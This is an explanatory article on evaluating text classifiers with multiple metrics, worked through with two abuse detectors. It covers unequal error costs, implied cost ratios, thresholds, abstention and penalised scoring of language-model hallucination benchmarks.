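# Evaluating text classifiers with several metrics: unequal error costs, weighted scores and comparison across tasks

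## Counting a classifier's errors

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter separates spam from ordinary email, an abuse detector flags abusive messages, and a sentiment model labels reviews as positive, negative or neutral. To evaluate a classifier, developers run it on a test set, a collection of texts with reference labels (usually from human annotators), and count where the classifier's labels match the reference labels. A metric is a formula that turns those counts into a single number. Many metrics are in use, and two of them can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

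Most of the vocabulary comes from the case of two classes. The positive class is the class that the classifier exists to detect, so for an abuse detector the abusive messages are the "positives". Each item in the test set then falls into one of four groups:

- a hit, or true positive: a positive item that the classifier flags
- a miss, or false negative: a positive item that it does not flag
- a false alarm, or false positive: a negative item that it flags
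- a correct rejection, or true negative: a negative item that it does not flag

These four counts form a table called the confusion matrix. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) puts the true classes in its rows, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predictions there, so the labels are worth checking before reading a cell.

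Suppose a platform tests two abuse detectors, A and B, on the same 10,000 messages, of which 500 are abusive. The prevalence, or share of items that truly belong to the positive class, is 5%.

| True class | A flags | A passes | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 400 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not abusive | 200 | 9,300 | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| All messages | 600 | 9,400 | 320 | 9,680 | 10,000 |

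### From score to decision

Most classifiers work in two stages, as Ferrer describes. The model gives each item a score, often an estimate of the probability that the item is positive, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. With two classes, the rule is a threshold. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) define the rule as flagging an item if its score is at or above the threshold and passing it otherwise. A message with a score of 0.62 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

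Lowering the threshold can only add flags, some of them hits and some false alarms, so misses fall while false alarms rise. Raising it does the reverse. A single model therefore has many possible confusion matrices, and A and B could even be the same model, with B at the higher threshold. Any metric computed from the four counts measures the model and its threshold together.

### Metrics computed from the four counts

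Accuracy is the share of items that the classifier gets right:

accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all items

A gets 9,700 messages right and B gets 9,780, so their accuracies are 0.970 and 0.978. Accuracy is the most common metric in much of machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy ranked first at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at both.

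Accuracy is hard to interpret when positives are rare. A program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.950 on these messages. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* points out that the same approach scores 99% for a class that makes up 1% of documents, and recommends precision, recall and F1 for small classes. The chance level of a metric is the score from guessing without reading the text. For accuracy, it changes with the prevalence of the positive class, so 0.97 means little unless one knows how common that class is.

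Three simple rates separate the two kinds of error:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, 0.667 for A and 0.938 for B. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative items that the classifier flags, about 0.021 for A and 0.002 for B. Specificity, another medical term, is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

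Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but they can give very different impressions of a classifier. Classifier A flags only about 2% of the harmless messages, yet a third of its flags are wrong, because there are 19 harmless messages for every abusive one. If half of the 10,000 messages were abusive and A kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 0.97.

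F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.02 has an F1 of about 0.04, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.51. Classifier A has an F1 of 0.727 and classifier B has 0.732. The gap is so small that A would be ahead if it had caught four more of the messages it missed. Flagging every message would give an F1 of 0.095.

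F-beta is the general version, in which the number beta sets the weight of recall:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

When beta is 1, the F-beta score is F1. A beta of 2 gives recall more weight, and the scores become 0.769 for A and 0.647 for B. A beta of 0.5 gives precision more weight, and the scores become 0.690 for A and 0.843 for B.

These formulas don't include correct rejections, so the number of these can vary freely without changing F1, as Powers (2020) objects in *Evaluation*. If the platform added 90,000 harmless messages to the test and A passed all of them, A's accuracy would rise from 0.970 to 0.997, but its F1 would stay at 0.727. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. A's F1 is 0.984 when the harmless messages are the positive class.

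Informedness brings the negative items back in:

informedness = recall − false-positive rate

A program that flags messages at random has an expected informedness of 0, because on average it flags abusive and harmless messages at the same rate, whatever share it flags. In *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*, Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) explain what a score above 0 means: a model that labels some share of the items correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest in proportion to the prevalence, has an expected informedness equal to that share. A scores 0.779 and B scores 0.598.

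Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recalls of all classes. With two classes, the recall of the negative class is 1 minus the false-positive rate:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + informedness) / 2

This gives 0.889 for A and 0.799 for B, against a chance level of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is informedness on another scale, so the two always rank two-class classifiers in the same order, and their agreement is not extra evidence.

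The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary statistical correlation between the true and the predicted classes, with each class written as 0 or 1:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(flagged × not flagged × positives × negatives)

For classifier A, the numerator is 400 × 9,300 − 200 × 100 = 3,700,000 and the denominator is about 5,176,000, which gives a score of 0.715. Classifier B scores 0.740. A perfect classifier scores 1, random guessing scores 0 on average, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1.

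Expected cost is the average cost per item once someone has put a price on each error. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs r units, then:

expected cost = (false alarms + r × misses) / all items

normalised expected cost = expected cost / the smaller of (r × prevalence) and (1 − prevalence)

The divisor is the cost of the best rule that ignores the text, which is either to pass everything or to flag everything. Ferrer recommends normalising because a value above 1 then means the system does worse than that rule.

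### Metrics computed from the scores

Sliding the threshold from high to low and plotting recall against the false-positive rate at each step draws the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering). The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one:

AUC = probability that a positive outscores a negative + ½ × probability of a tie

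On the platform's test set, this means comparing 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairs. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The counts for A and B are not enough to calculate an AUC, because they describe only one threshold each. Powers shows that if someone draws the curve through a single point, the area under it is the average of recall and specificity, which is the same as balanced accuracy.

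AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration concerns their size. In its usual definition, which Ferrer sets beside a variant based on costs, a classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies:

share of positives among items with score s = s

If a calibrated detector gives 200 messages a score of 0.3, about 60 of them should be abusive. Good calibration alone does not make a detector useful. A program that gave every message a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated on this test set, but its AUC would be 0.5.

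### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the confusion matrix has one row and one column per class. Precision, recall and F1 can still be computed for each class by treating that class as positive and all others as negative. Two common ways to average over the classes are macro and micro averaging. Macro averaging computes the metric for each class and takes the plain mean. Micro averaging adds up the hits, misses and false alarms of all classes and then computes the metric once from the totals.

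In an example from Stanford NLP, a classifier for a rare topic has 10 hits and 10 false alarms, a precision of 0.5, and a classifier for a common topic has 90 hits and 10 false alarms, a precision of 0.9. Macro precision is the mean of the two, 0.7. Micro precision is 100 / 120, or 0.83, much closer to the figure for the common topic. The same effect appears on Reuters-21578, a collection of newswire articles in which the number of articles per topic varies widely. Over 90 topics, naive Bayes reached a micro F1 of 80% but a macro F1 of 47%, because it did badly on topics with around ten training examples.

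When every item has exactly one true class and receives exactly one label, micro F1 is the same as accuracy. Each wrong label is a false alarm for the class the classifier chose and a miss for the class it should have chosen. The total numbers of false alarms and misses are therefore equal, so micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal the share of correct labels. Micro F1 and accuracy are not the same for collections like Reuters-21578, where an article can have several topics or none.

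Macro recall extends balanced accuracy to any number of classes. Opitz describes it as the chance that the classifier correctly labels a random item from a randomly chosen class. With n classes, random guessing scores 1/n on average.

"Macro F1" is the name of two different metrics:

first version = mean of the F1 scores of all classes

second version = 2 × macro precision × macro recall / (macro precision + macro recall)

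If abusive and harmless messages count equally as classes, A scores 0.856 on the first version and 0.858 on the second, while B scores 0.860 and 0.871. B's lead is about three times as large on the second version. According to a proof that Opitz cites, the two versions can differ by up to 0.5 in extreme cases. Opitz read the overview papers of 42 classification contests from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team in the 2023 round reported that it developed its system with the first version, unaware that the organisers used the second.

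MCC also extends to several classes:

MCC = (accuracy − chance agreement) / √((1 − sum of squared predicted shares) × (1 − sum of squared true shares))

A class's predicted share is the fraction of items the classifier assigns to it, and its true share is the fraction that actually belong to it. The chance agreement is the product of these two shares, summed over all classes. With two classes, this gives the same value as the earlier formula.

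*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls micro-averaged and macro-averaged F1 bad practice for multi-class problems, because they replace the system's single decision about each item with separate detection problems. It recommends expected cost instead, with a cost assigned to each kind of confusion. The objection is strongest when each item gets one label. It is weaker for collections like Reuters-21578, where the system makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every topic.

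### The two detectors compared

| Metric | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.970 | 0.978 | B |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.938 | B |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.732 | B |
| MCC | 0.715 | 0.740 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.889 | 0.799 | A |
| Informedness | 0.779 | 0.598 | A |

Of the single-number metrics, accuracy, F1 and MCC rank B higher, while balanced accuracy and informedness rank A higher. All five are calculated correctly from the same 10,000 messages. B makes 220 errors and A makes 300, but B lets through 100 more abusive messages, while A wrongly flags 180 more harmless ones. These results leave open which classifier the platform should use.

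## Putting a cost on each kind of error

Choosing between A and B requires a price for each kind of error. A cost matrix holds these prices, with a row for each true class and a column for each decision. Suppose the platform considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm:

| True class | Flag | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0 | 10 |
| Not abusive | 1 | 0 |

The unit of cost is arbitrary. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every cost (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). Costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

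At these prices, the expected costs per message are:

A: (200 × 1 + 100 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.120

B: (20 × 1 + 200 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.202

Passing every message would cost 0.50 per message, and flagging every message would cost 0.95. Dividing each detector's expected cost by the smaller figure gives normalised expected costs of 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B. A therefore removes about 76% of the cost of having no detector, and B removes about 60%.

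### The break-even cost ratio

The cost ratio r, of a miss to a false alarm, was 10 in that calculation. Compared with B, A has 180 more false alarms and 100 fewer misses, so the two cost the same when r is 180 / 100 = 1.8. Above that, A is cheaper. Including the two rules that ignore the text gives the full picture for this test set:

| Cost ratio r | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Pass everything |
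| 0.07 to 1.8 | B |
| 1.8 to 93 | A |
| Above 93 | Flag everything |

If a false alarm costs five times as much as a miss, r is 0.2. The normalised costs are then 2.2 for A and 0.6 for B. A is worse than flagging nothing, even though its accuracy is 0.97.

The break-even ratio also depends on how common abuse is. Ferrer suggests calculating expected cost with the prevalence that developers expect in actual use, while keeping the error rates from the test set:

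expected cost = r × prevalence × (1 − recall) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If only 1% of live messages are abusive, the break-even ratio rises from 1.8 to about 9.4. At r = 10 the detectors then have almost equal normalised costs, 0.41 for A and 0.42 for B. This assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in use, which may not be true if live abuse differs from the abuse in the test set.

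### The best threshold

The same prices determine where to set the threshold. Suppose a detector gives a message a calibrated probability p of being abusive. Flagging the message costs 1 unit if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − p. Passing it costs r units if it is abusive, so the expected cost of passing is r × p. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

1 − p ≤ r × p, or p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

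The best threshold is therefore 0.5 when the errors cost the same, 0.83 when r is 0.2, and 0.09 when r is 10. When r is 10, the platform should flag many messages that are probably harmless. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Elkan's general formula also allows correct decisions to have costs. What matters is how much worse each error is than the correct decision for the same item:

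r = (cost of a miss − cost of a hit) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct rejection)

Both differences should be positive. If only one of them is, the best policy is to give every item the same label.

The costs can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only when it is above 23%. A platform could likewise use a lower threshold for threats than for insults.

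All of this requires calibrated probabilities. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features of a text as independent within each class, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although Elkan notes that it usually ranks items correctly. For a model like this, developers can compute the cost on held-out data at many thresholds and choose the threshold with the lowest cost. The Python machine learning library scikit-learn has a tool for tuning the threshold to stated gains and costs.

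Probabilities that were right at one prevalence are also wrong at another. Elkan derives a correction that assumes the texts within each class stay the same. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

If abuse falls from 5% to 1% of messages, a message's probability of being abusive drops from 0.30 to about 0.08. At r = 10, this moves the message from well above the threshold to just below it.

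Some developers instead try to build costs into training by changing the mix of examples. Elkan proves that, for a learner with a decision threshold of 0.5, r = 10 requires keeping a tenth of the negative examples. But changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, so Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

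### When most metrics favour the wrong classifier

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, tell a fictional story about a factory that sorts electronic components. Half of the components are long-life and half are short-life. Short-life components go into expensive devices, but do great damage in a device that needs a long-life one. The factory's gains per component, in dollars, are:

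| True class | Sorted as long-life | Sorted as short-life |
|---|---|---|
| Long-life | 15 | −35 |
| Short-life | −335 | 165 |

The factory has two classifiers, X and Y. With long-life as the positive class, Y scores higher on accuracy (0.75 against 0.62), precision (0.70 against 0.64), F1 (0.77 against 0.59) and MCC (0.51 against 0.24). X scores higher on only one of the seven metrics, specificity (0.70 against 0.64). Yet the factory earns $3.50 per component with X and loses $3.50 per component with Y.

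This happens because sorting a short-life component wrongly costs $500 more than sorting it correctly, while the difference for a long-life component is $50. Y makes fewer errors overall, but the short-life components it sorts wrongly make up 18% of all components, compared with 15% for X.

Most of the money depends on the short-life components, but that isn't enough to justify using specificity, because the choice also depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Dyrland and colleagues tested this by changing the gains while keeping short-life as the class where errors matter more. This time Y earned more, $7.30 against $4.70, so specificity would have picked the wrong classifier.

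Normalising the costs also shows that the manager in the original story should have rejected both X and Y. Sorting every component as short-life would earn 0.5 × 165 − 0.5 × 35 = $65 per component, and X and Y have normalised expected costs of about 3.5 and 3.7.

Dyrland and colleagues use decision theory to argue that a metric for ranking classifiers must be linear in the confusion matrix. Each decision has a value that depends on the decision and the true class, and the value of a batch is the sum of the values of its items. The average value per item is therefore the sum of the cell values, each weighted by the share of items in that cell. The cell values can't depend on these shares, because then the value of a single false positive would be unknown until the whole batch was classified. A metric that isn't linear, and doesn't always give the same ranking as one that is, will put some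 pairs of classifiers in the wrong order whatever the true values are. F1 and MCC are among the metrics that fail this condition.

The argument assumes that costs add up item by item, which is not always true. Suppose moderators check every flag and can handle 400 per 10,000 messages. B's 320 flags fit within that limit but A's 600 do not, so the cost of one more false alarm depends on how many flags are already waiting. Going back to F1 wouldn't solve this, because F1 doesn't reflect staffing limits. The platform could instead compare the detectors at thresholds that produce no more than 400 flags.

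### Finding the costs

Ferrer advises setting costs with experts in the task. Asking them for the same cost ratio in several ways helps, because people often find ratios hard to judge.

One way to set r is to ask how many harmless messages the platform would be willing to flag to stop one more abusive message. Anyone who would accept two should choose A over B, because A wrongly flags 1.8 more harmless messages for each extra abusive message it stops.

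Another way is to ask how likely a message must be to be abusive before flagging it is the right decision. An answer of p implies that r = (1 − p) / p, so 20% implies a cost ratio of 4. Net benefit, a metric from medicine that Ferrer describes, uses the same relationship to weight false alarms. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, but would not flag a message with a 20% chance of being abusive, has given inconsistent answers and should reconsider both.

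Costs can also be calculated from the consequences of each error. In the factory story, the loss of $335 is an average over what might happen later, since not every wrongly used component breaks its device and not every customer asks for a refund. A platform could do a similar calculation for its abuse detector. If a quarter of wrongly flagged senders appeal and each appeal takes $4 of staff time, a false alarm costs $1. If half of the recipients of missed abuse report it, at $4 per report, and one in a hundred leaves the platform, at a loss of $300, a miss costs $2 + $3 = $5, so the cost ratio is 5. This leaves out the recipients' distress, which is the main reason for having an abuse detector, so 5 is better treated as a minimum.

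All the entries in a cost matrix should be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found that the matrix for the German credit dataset, a public collection of loan applications, breaks this rule. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The 1 is a missed profit, which is measured from a different starting point than the actual loss of 5.

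To show the effect, Elkan compares four customers, one in each cell of the matrix, with four who all borrow and repay. The bank's real results differ by 8, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. This discrepancy affects totals and comparisons between groups with different default rates. It doesn't affect the best threshold or the ranking of classifiers on a single test set, because these depend only on the differences between matrix entries within each true class.

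### Using uncertain costs

Often people can only agree on a range for r. Comparing that range with the break-even ratio shows whether the uncertainty affects the choice of classifier. At a prevalence of 5%, A has a lower cost than B for every r from 3 to 30, so people who agree on that range don't need a more exact figure. If the range is 1 to 10, the choice depends on r, and it's worth trying to narrow the range.

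Dyrland and colleagues recommend giving each possible cost matrix a probability and using the average matrix. This is reasonable but easy to get wrong, because the result can depend on which cost is fixed at 1. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 or 10. If a false alarm always costs 1 unit, a miss costs 5.5 units on average, and A clearly has the lower cost. If a miss always costs 1 unit, a false alarm costs either 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. The cost ratio is then 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, and the detectors are tied. To avoid this, the platform should average costs in a real unit, such as dollars or hours.

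A reasonable worry is that rough costs might be worse than an ordinary metric. Dyrland and colleagues tested this with a simulation. For each trial they drew:

- a "true" matrix of values, on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0
- a share for the positive class, anywhere between 0 and 100%
- two classifiers, with recall and specificity between 0.5 and 1 and a median of about 0.85

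They ranked the two classifiers by the true values, by several common metrics, and by a version of the matrix with random errors. In a million trials with true matrices spread evenly over the possible range, accuracy was the best common metric and misranked 8.7% of pairs. The matrix with errors of standard deviation 0.1 misranked 4%. Inaccurate matrices still did better than the common metrics up to a standard deviation of 0.15, or even 0.25.

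These percentages depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Recall and specificity were independent, so in half of the pairs one classifier was better on both. Accuracy always ranks such pairs correctly, as does any cost matrix in which errors are worse than correct decisions. Among pairs with a trade-off, like A and B, the percentages are therefore about 17% and 8%. Few of the simulated problems resembled abuse detection. Only one in ten had a class as rare as 5%, and only about 13% had one error more than ten times as costly as the other.

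If one kind of error has 100 times the cost of the other, the smaller cost is only 0.01 on the simulation's scale, and a mistake of 0.1 in estimating it is ten times its size. People estimating such a ratio seem more likely to be wrong by a factor of two or three. The simulation is therefore good evidence for using rough costs when the two kinds of error are of broadly similar importance, but much weaker evidence when one is far more serious.

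### When different people bear the costs

A single cost ratio combines the interests of different groups. On the example platform, senders suffer from false alarms, recipients suffer from misses, and moderators have to review the flags:

| Group and burden | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Senders: harmless messages flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Recipients: abusive messages delivered | 100 | 200 |
| Moderators: flags to review | 600 | 320 |

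B is better for senders and moderators, and A is better for recipients. Combining their costs into one total requires a weight for each group. Choosing the weights is partly a question of fairness, so the platform should also publish the separate figures. If a wrong flag costs a sender 1 unit, a delivered abusive message costs its recipient 5 units, and reviewing a flag costs k units, the totals are 700 + 600k for A and 1,020 + 320k for B. A has the lower total when k is less than about 1.14.

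Research on spam filters shows how much these costs depend on what happens after a message is flagged. Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, counted each legitimate message as λ messages, so blocking one was as bad as letting λ spam messages through. With spam as the positive class, λ is 1 / r. They compared each filter with having no filter:

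total cost ratio = all spam messages / (λ × legitimate messages blocked + spam messages let through)

If cost means wasted time, the total cost ratio is the time it takes to delete all the spam by hand, divided by the time users still lose with the filter. A value above 1 means the filter helps. The ratio equals 1 divided by the normalised expected cost when the best rule that ignores the text is to let everything through.

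In *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000), the same group set λ at 999 (a threshold of 0.999) for a system that deletes blocked messages. They used 1 and 9 (thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9) for systems with a safety net, such as letting senders re-send to a private address. They concluded that the filter was useful with a safety net but not viable without one.

*Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), a companion study, gives the following results for naive Bayes with its best settings on a public collection called Ling-Spam:

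| λ | Recall | Precision | Total cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.35% | 99.02% | 5.41 |
| 9 | 77.57% | 99.45% | 3.82 |
| 999 | 63.67% | 100.00% | 2.86 |

The value of 2.86 depends on the filter having blocked no legitimate messages, so it does not contradict the conclusion that the filter was not viable at λ = 999. PU1, another collection that the group used, has 1,099 messages, of which about 481 are spam. With λ at 999, blocking a single legitimate message there would outweigh letting all the spam through. The absence of such mistakes on one test set is weak evidence that a filter will never make one.

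Safety nets reduce the cost of a false alarm but shift some of the work to other people. Asking senders to re-send their messages keeps recipients from losing mail but takes the senders' time. A platform makes a similar change when it hides flagged messages behind a warning instead of deleting them. This raises its cost ratio, so a lower threshold becomes reasonable without any change to the model.

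### Abstaining as a third decision

Classifiers can have more decisions than classes. In a medical example from Ferrer, the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", but the possible decisions are to operate, to send the patient home or to do more tests. The third decision adds a column to the cost matrix.

Suppose the abuse detector can send a message to a moderator, who always decides correctly, at a cost of k units. This is the cheapest option when k is less than both 1 − p, the expected cost of flagging, and r × p, the expected cost of passing:

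k / r < p < 1 − k

With r = 10 and k = 0.3, the detector should pass messages with a probability below 0.03, flag those above 0.70, and send the rest to a moderator. Review is never worthwhile if it costs more than r / (1 + r), which is 0.91 units here. If moderators sometimes made mistakes, the range of probabilities worth sending to them would be narrower.

A system that answers questions has a similar choice when it can reply that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs w points and abstaining earns 0. If the system's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is c − w × (1 − c). This is above 0 when:

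c > w / (1 + w)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular language model benchmarks they examined used this kind of right-or-wrong marking. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, along with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for wrong answers. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. They argue that without a stated threshold, no model will be best in general, because models must trade off answering more questions against making fewer errors.

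Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of factual knowledge that does penalise wrong answers. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Models answer without search tools, after an instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions, so w is 1 and it pays to answer only when confidence is above 0.5. A separate "hallucination rate" measures guessing:

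hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has results from October 2026 for three models that differ greatly in how often they guess. The table shows how they would score with other penalties:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 48 | −90 |
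| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

A different model scores best at each penalty. The scores at w = 9, and the 65 for Claude Opus 5.5, are estimates from rounded published figures. The models might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty of 9, so the last column shows how their existing behaviour scores under that penalty, not the best they could do.

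*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports November hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate leaves out every question that a model answered correctly, so these figures don't mean that the models were wrong on more than half of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 50%, for example, corresponds to wrong answers on about 17% of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test despite its 59% rate. The 2026 rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed saturated and public questions from the test in October and added new ones.

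## The costs that common metrics take for granted

Most metrics imply a cost ratio even when nobody has chosen one. A metric's implied r is the number of added false alarms that would cancel the improvement from removing one miss. Metrics disagree about detectors A and B because their implied ratios lie on different sides of 1.8, the ratio at which the two detectors break even.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

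Accuracy has an implied r of 1, because one more error of either kind lowers it by the same amount. Flores and colleagues object that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) writes accuracy in a form that makes it easy to compare with balanced accuracy:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

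Accuracy on the platform's messages is a weighted average of recall, with a weight of 5%, and specificity, with a weight of 95%. One miss lowers recall by 1/500, and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,500. After weighting, either error lowers accuracy by 1/10,000.

Balanced accuracy gives recall and specificity half of the weight each. A miss then lowers the score by 1/1,000 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/19,000, so the implied r is 19. In general, it is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives:

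1 − balanced accuracy = (r × misses + false alarms) / (2 × negatives), with r = negatives / positives

This is 2,100 / 19,000, or 0.111, for A and 3,820 / 19,000, or 0.201, for B. Informedness is balanced accuracy on another scale, so it implies the same cost ratio. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for r = 19 is 1 / 20, which is the prevalence. A detector tuned for balanced accuracy will therefore flag every message that is more likely than average to be abusive.

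Other weights on recall and specificity correspond to other cost ratios. The weight on recall for a given r is:

weight on recall = r × prevalence / (r × prevalence + 1 − prevalence)

At r = 10 this is about 0.34. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a weighted accuracy for this purpose, aiming to minimise the total cost of classification. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that equal costs and costs inversely proportional to class size are both chosen for convenience and are almost certainly wrong for any particular problem.

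### The dispute over balanced accuracy

Ferrer and Dyrland et al. both want costs to decide which classifier is best, but they disagree about balanced accuracy. Ferrer treats it as an expected cost in which errors on rarer classes cost more, and maintains this position in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025). Dyrland et al. list balanced accuracy as an unacceptable metric, along with F1 and MCC.

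The two sides disagree because they allow a cost to depend on different things. Dyrland and colleagues require the value of a decision to be independent of how common the classes are. They do let a metric multiply all its values by a single factor that depends on prevalence, so they accept recall. Balanced accuracy needs two different factors, 1 / positives for recall and 1 / negatives for specificity, so it doesn't meet their requirement. They link this dependence to a "scarcity bias", the assumption that a class must be valuable to detect because it is rare.

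On a single test set, the numbers of positives and negatives are fixed, so balanced accuracy ranks every pair of classifiers exactly as a cost matrix with r = 19 would. If the true ratio is 19, it misranks no pairs. The claim by Dyrland and colleagues that it misranks some pairs in every classification problem is therefore too strong in that setting. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reaches a compatible result from different axioms, with balanced accuracy belonging to its family of valid ranking scores when the prevalence is fixed.

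The objection becomes important when prevalence varies. Suppose the true r is 5, and abuse falls from 5% to 1% of messages while both detectors keep their error rates. The expected costs per message change as follows:

| Prevalence | A | B | Cheaper | r implied by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.070 | 0.102 | A | 19 |
| 1% | 0.031 | 0.022 | B | 99 |

Balanced accuracy is 0.889 for A and 0.799 for B in both rows. A platform that relied on it would keep A after B had become the better choice, because the weight it implicitly gives each miss rose fivefold when abuse became rarer.

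### F-beta

The usual formula for F-beta makes its costs hard to see. Ferrer rearranges it by subtracting the score from 1. Written with counts, the score is:

F-beta = (1 + beta²) × hits / ((1 + beta²) × hits + beta² × misses + false alarms)

Subtracting this from 1 leaves beta² × misses + false alarms on top. The bottom can be regrouped as beta² × (hits + misses) plus (hits + false alarms). Hits and misses together are the positives, and hits and false alarms together are the flagged items, so:

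1 − F-beta = (beta² × misses + false alarms) / (beta² × positives + items flagged)

With beta at 1, this gives 300 / 1,100 = 0.273 for A and 220 / 820 = 0.268 for B, which equal 1 minus their F1 scores of 0.727 and 0.732.

The numerator is a total cost with r = beta². The denominator is larger for a detector that flags more messages, which raises its F-beta. A makes 36% more errors than B but flags almost twice as many messages, so their scores are nearly equal. A third detector with 100 misses and 120 false alarms makes 220 errors, the same number as B, but it flags 520 messages and has an F1 of 0.784.

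Ferrer gives a more extreme example, in which 100 of 1,000 items are positive. A system with 10 misses and 90 false alarms makes 100 errors, as many as a system that flags nothing. Its F1 is still 0.64, compared with 0.18 for flagging everything. Ferrer finds it odd to give credit for flagging more, since a flag has no value in itself, and advises anyone who cares more about misses to explicitly give misses a higher cost.

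Among detectors with the same number of errors, the one that flags more must have fewer misses and more false alarms. The credit for flagging is therefore a higher price on misses, and its size can be worked out. Removing one miss adds 1 + beta² to the top of the original F-beta formula and 1 to the bottom. Each extra false alarm adds 1 to the bottom. The score stays the same after r extra false alarms if 1 + beta² = F-beta × (1 + r), so:

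implied r = (1 + beta²) / F-beta − 1

The r implied by F1 is about 1.75 near A and 1.73 near B. Both are just under the break-even ratio of 1.8, which is why B is only slightly ahead. The implied r is 1 for a perfect classifier, 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and 9 at an F1 of 0.2. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. A weak detector tuned for F1 gets a much lower threshold than a strong one, even if errors cost the same for both.

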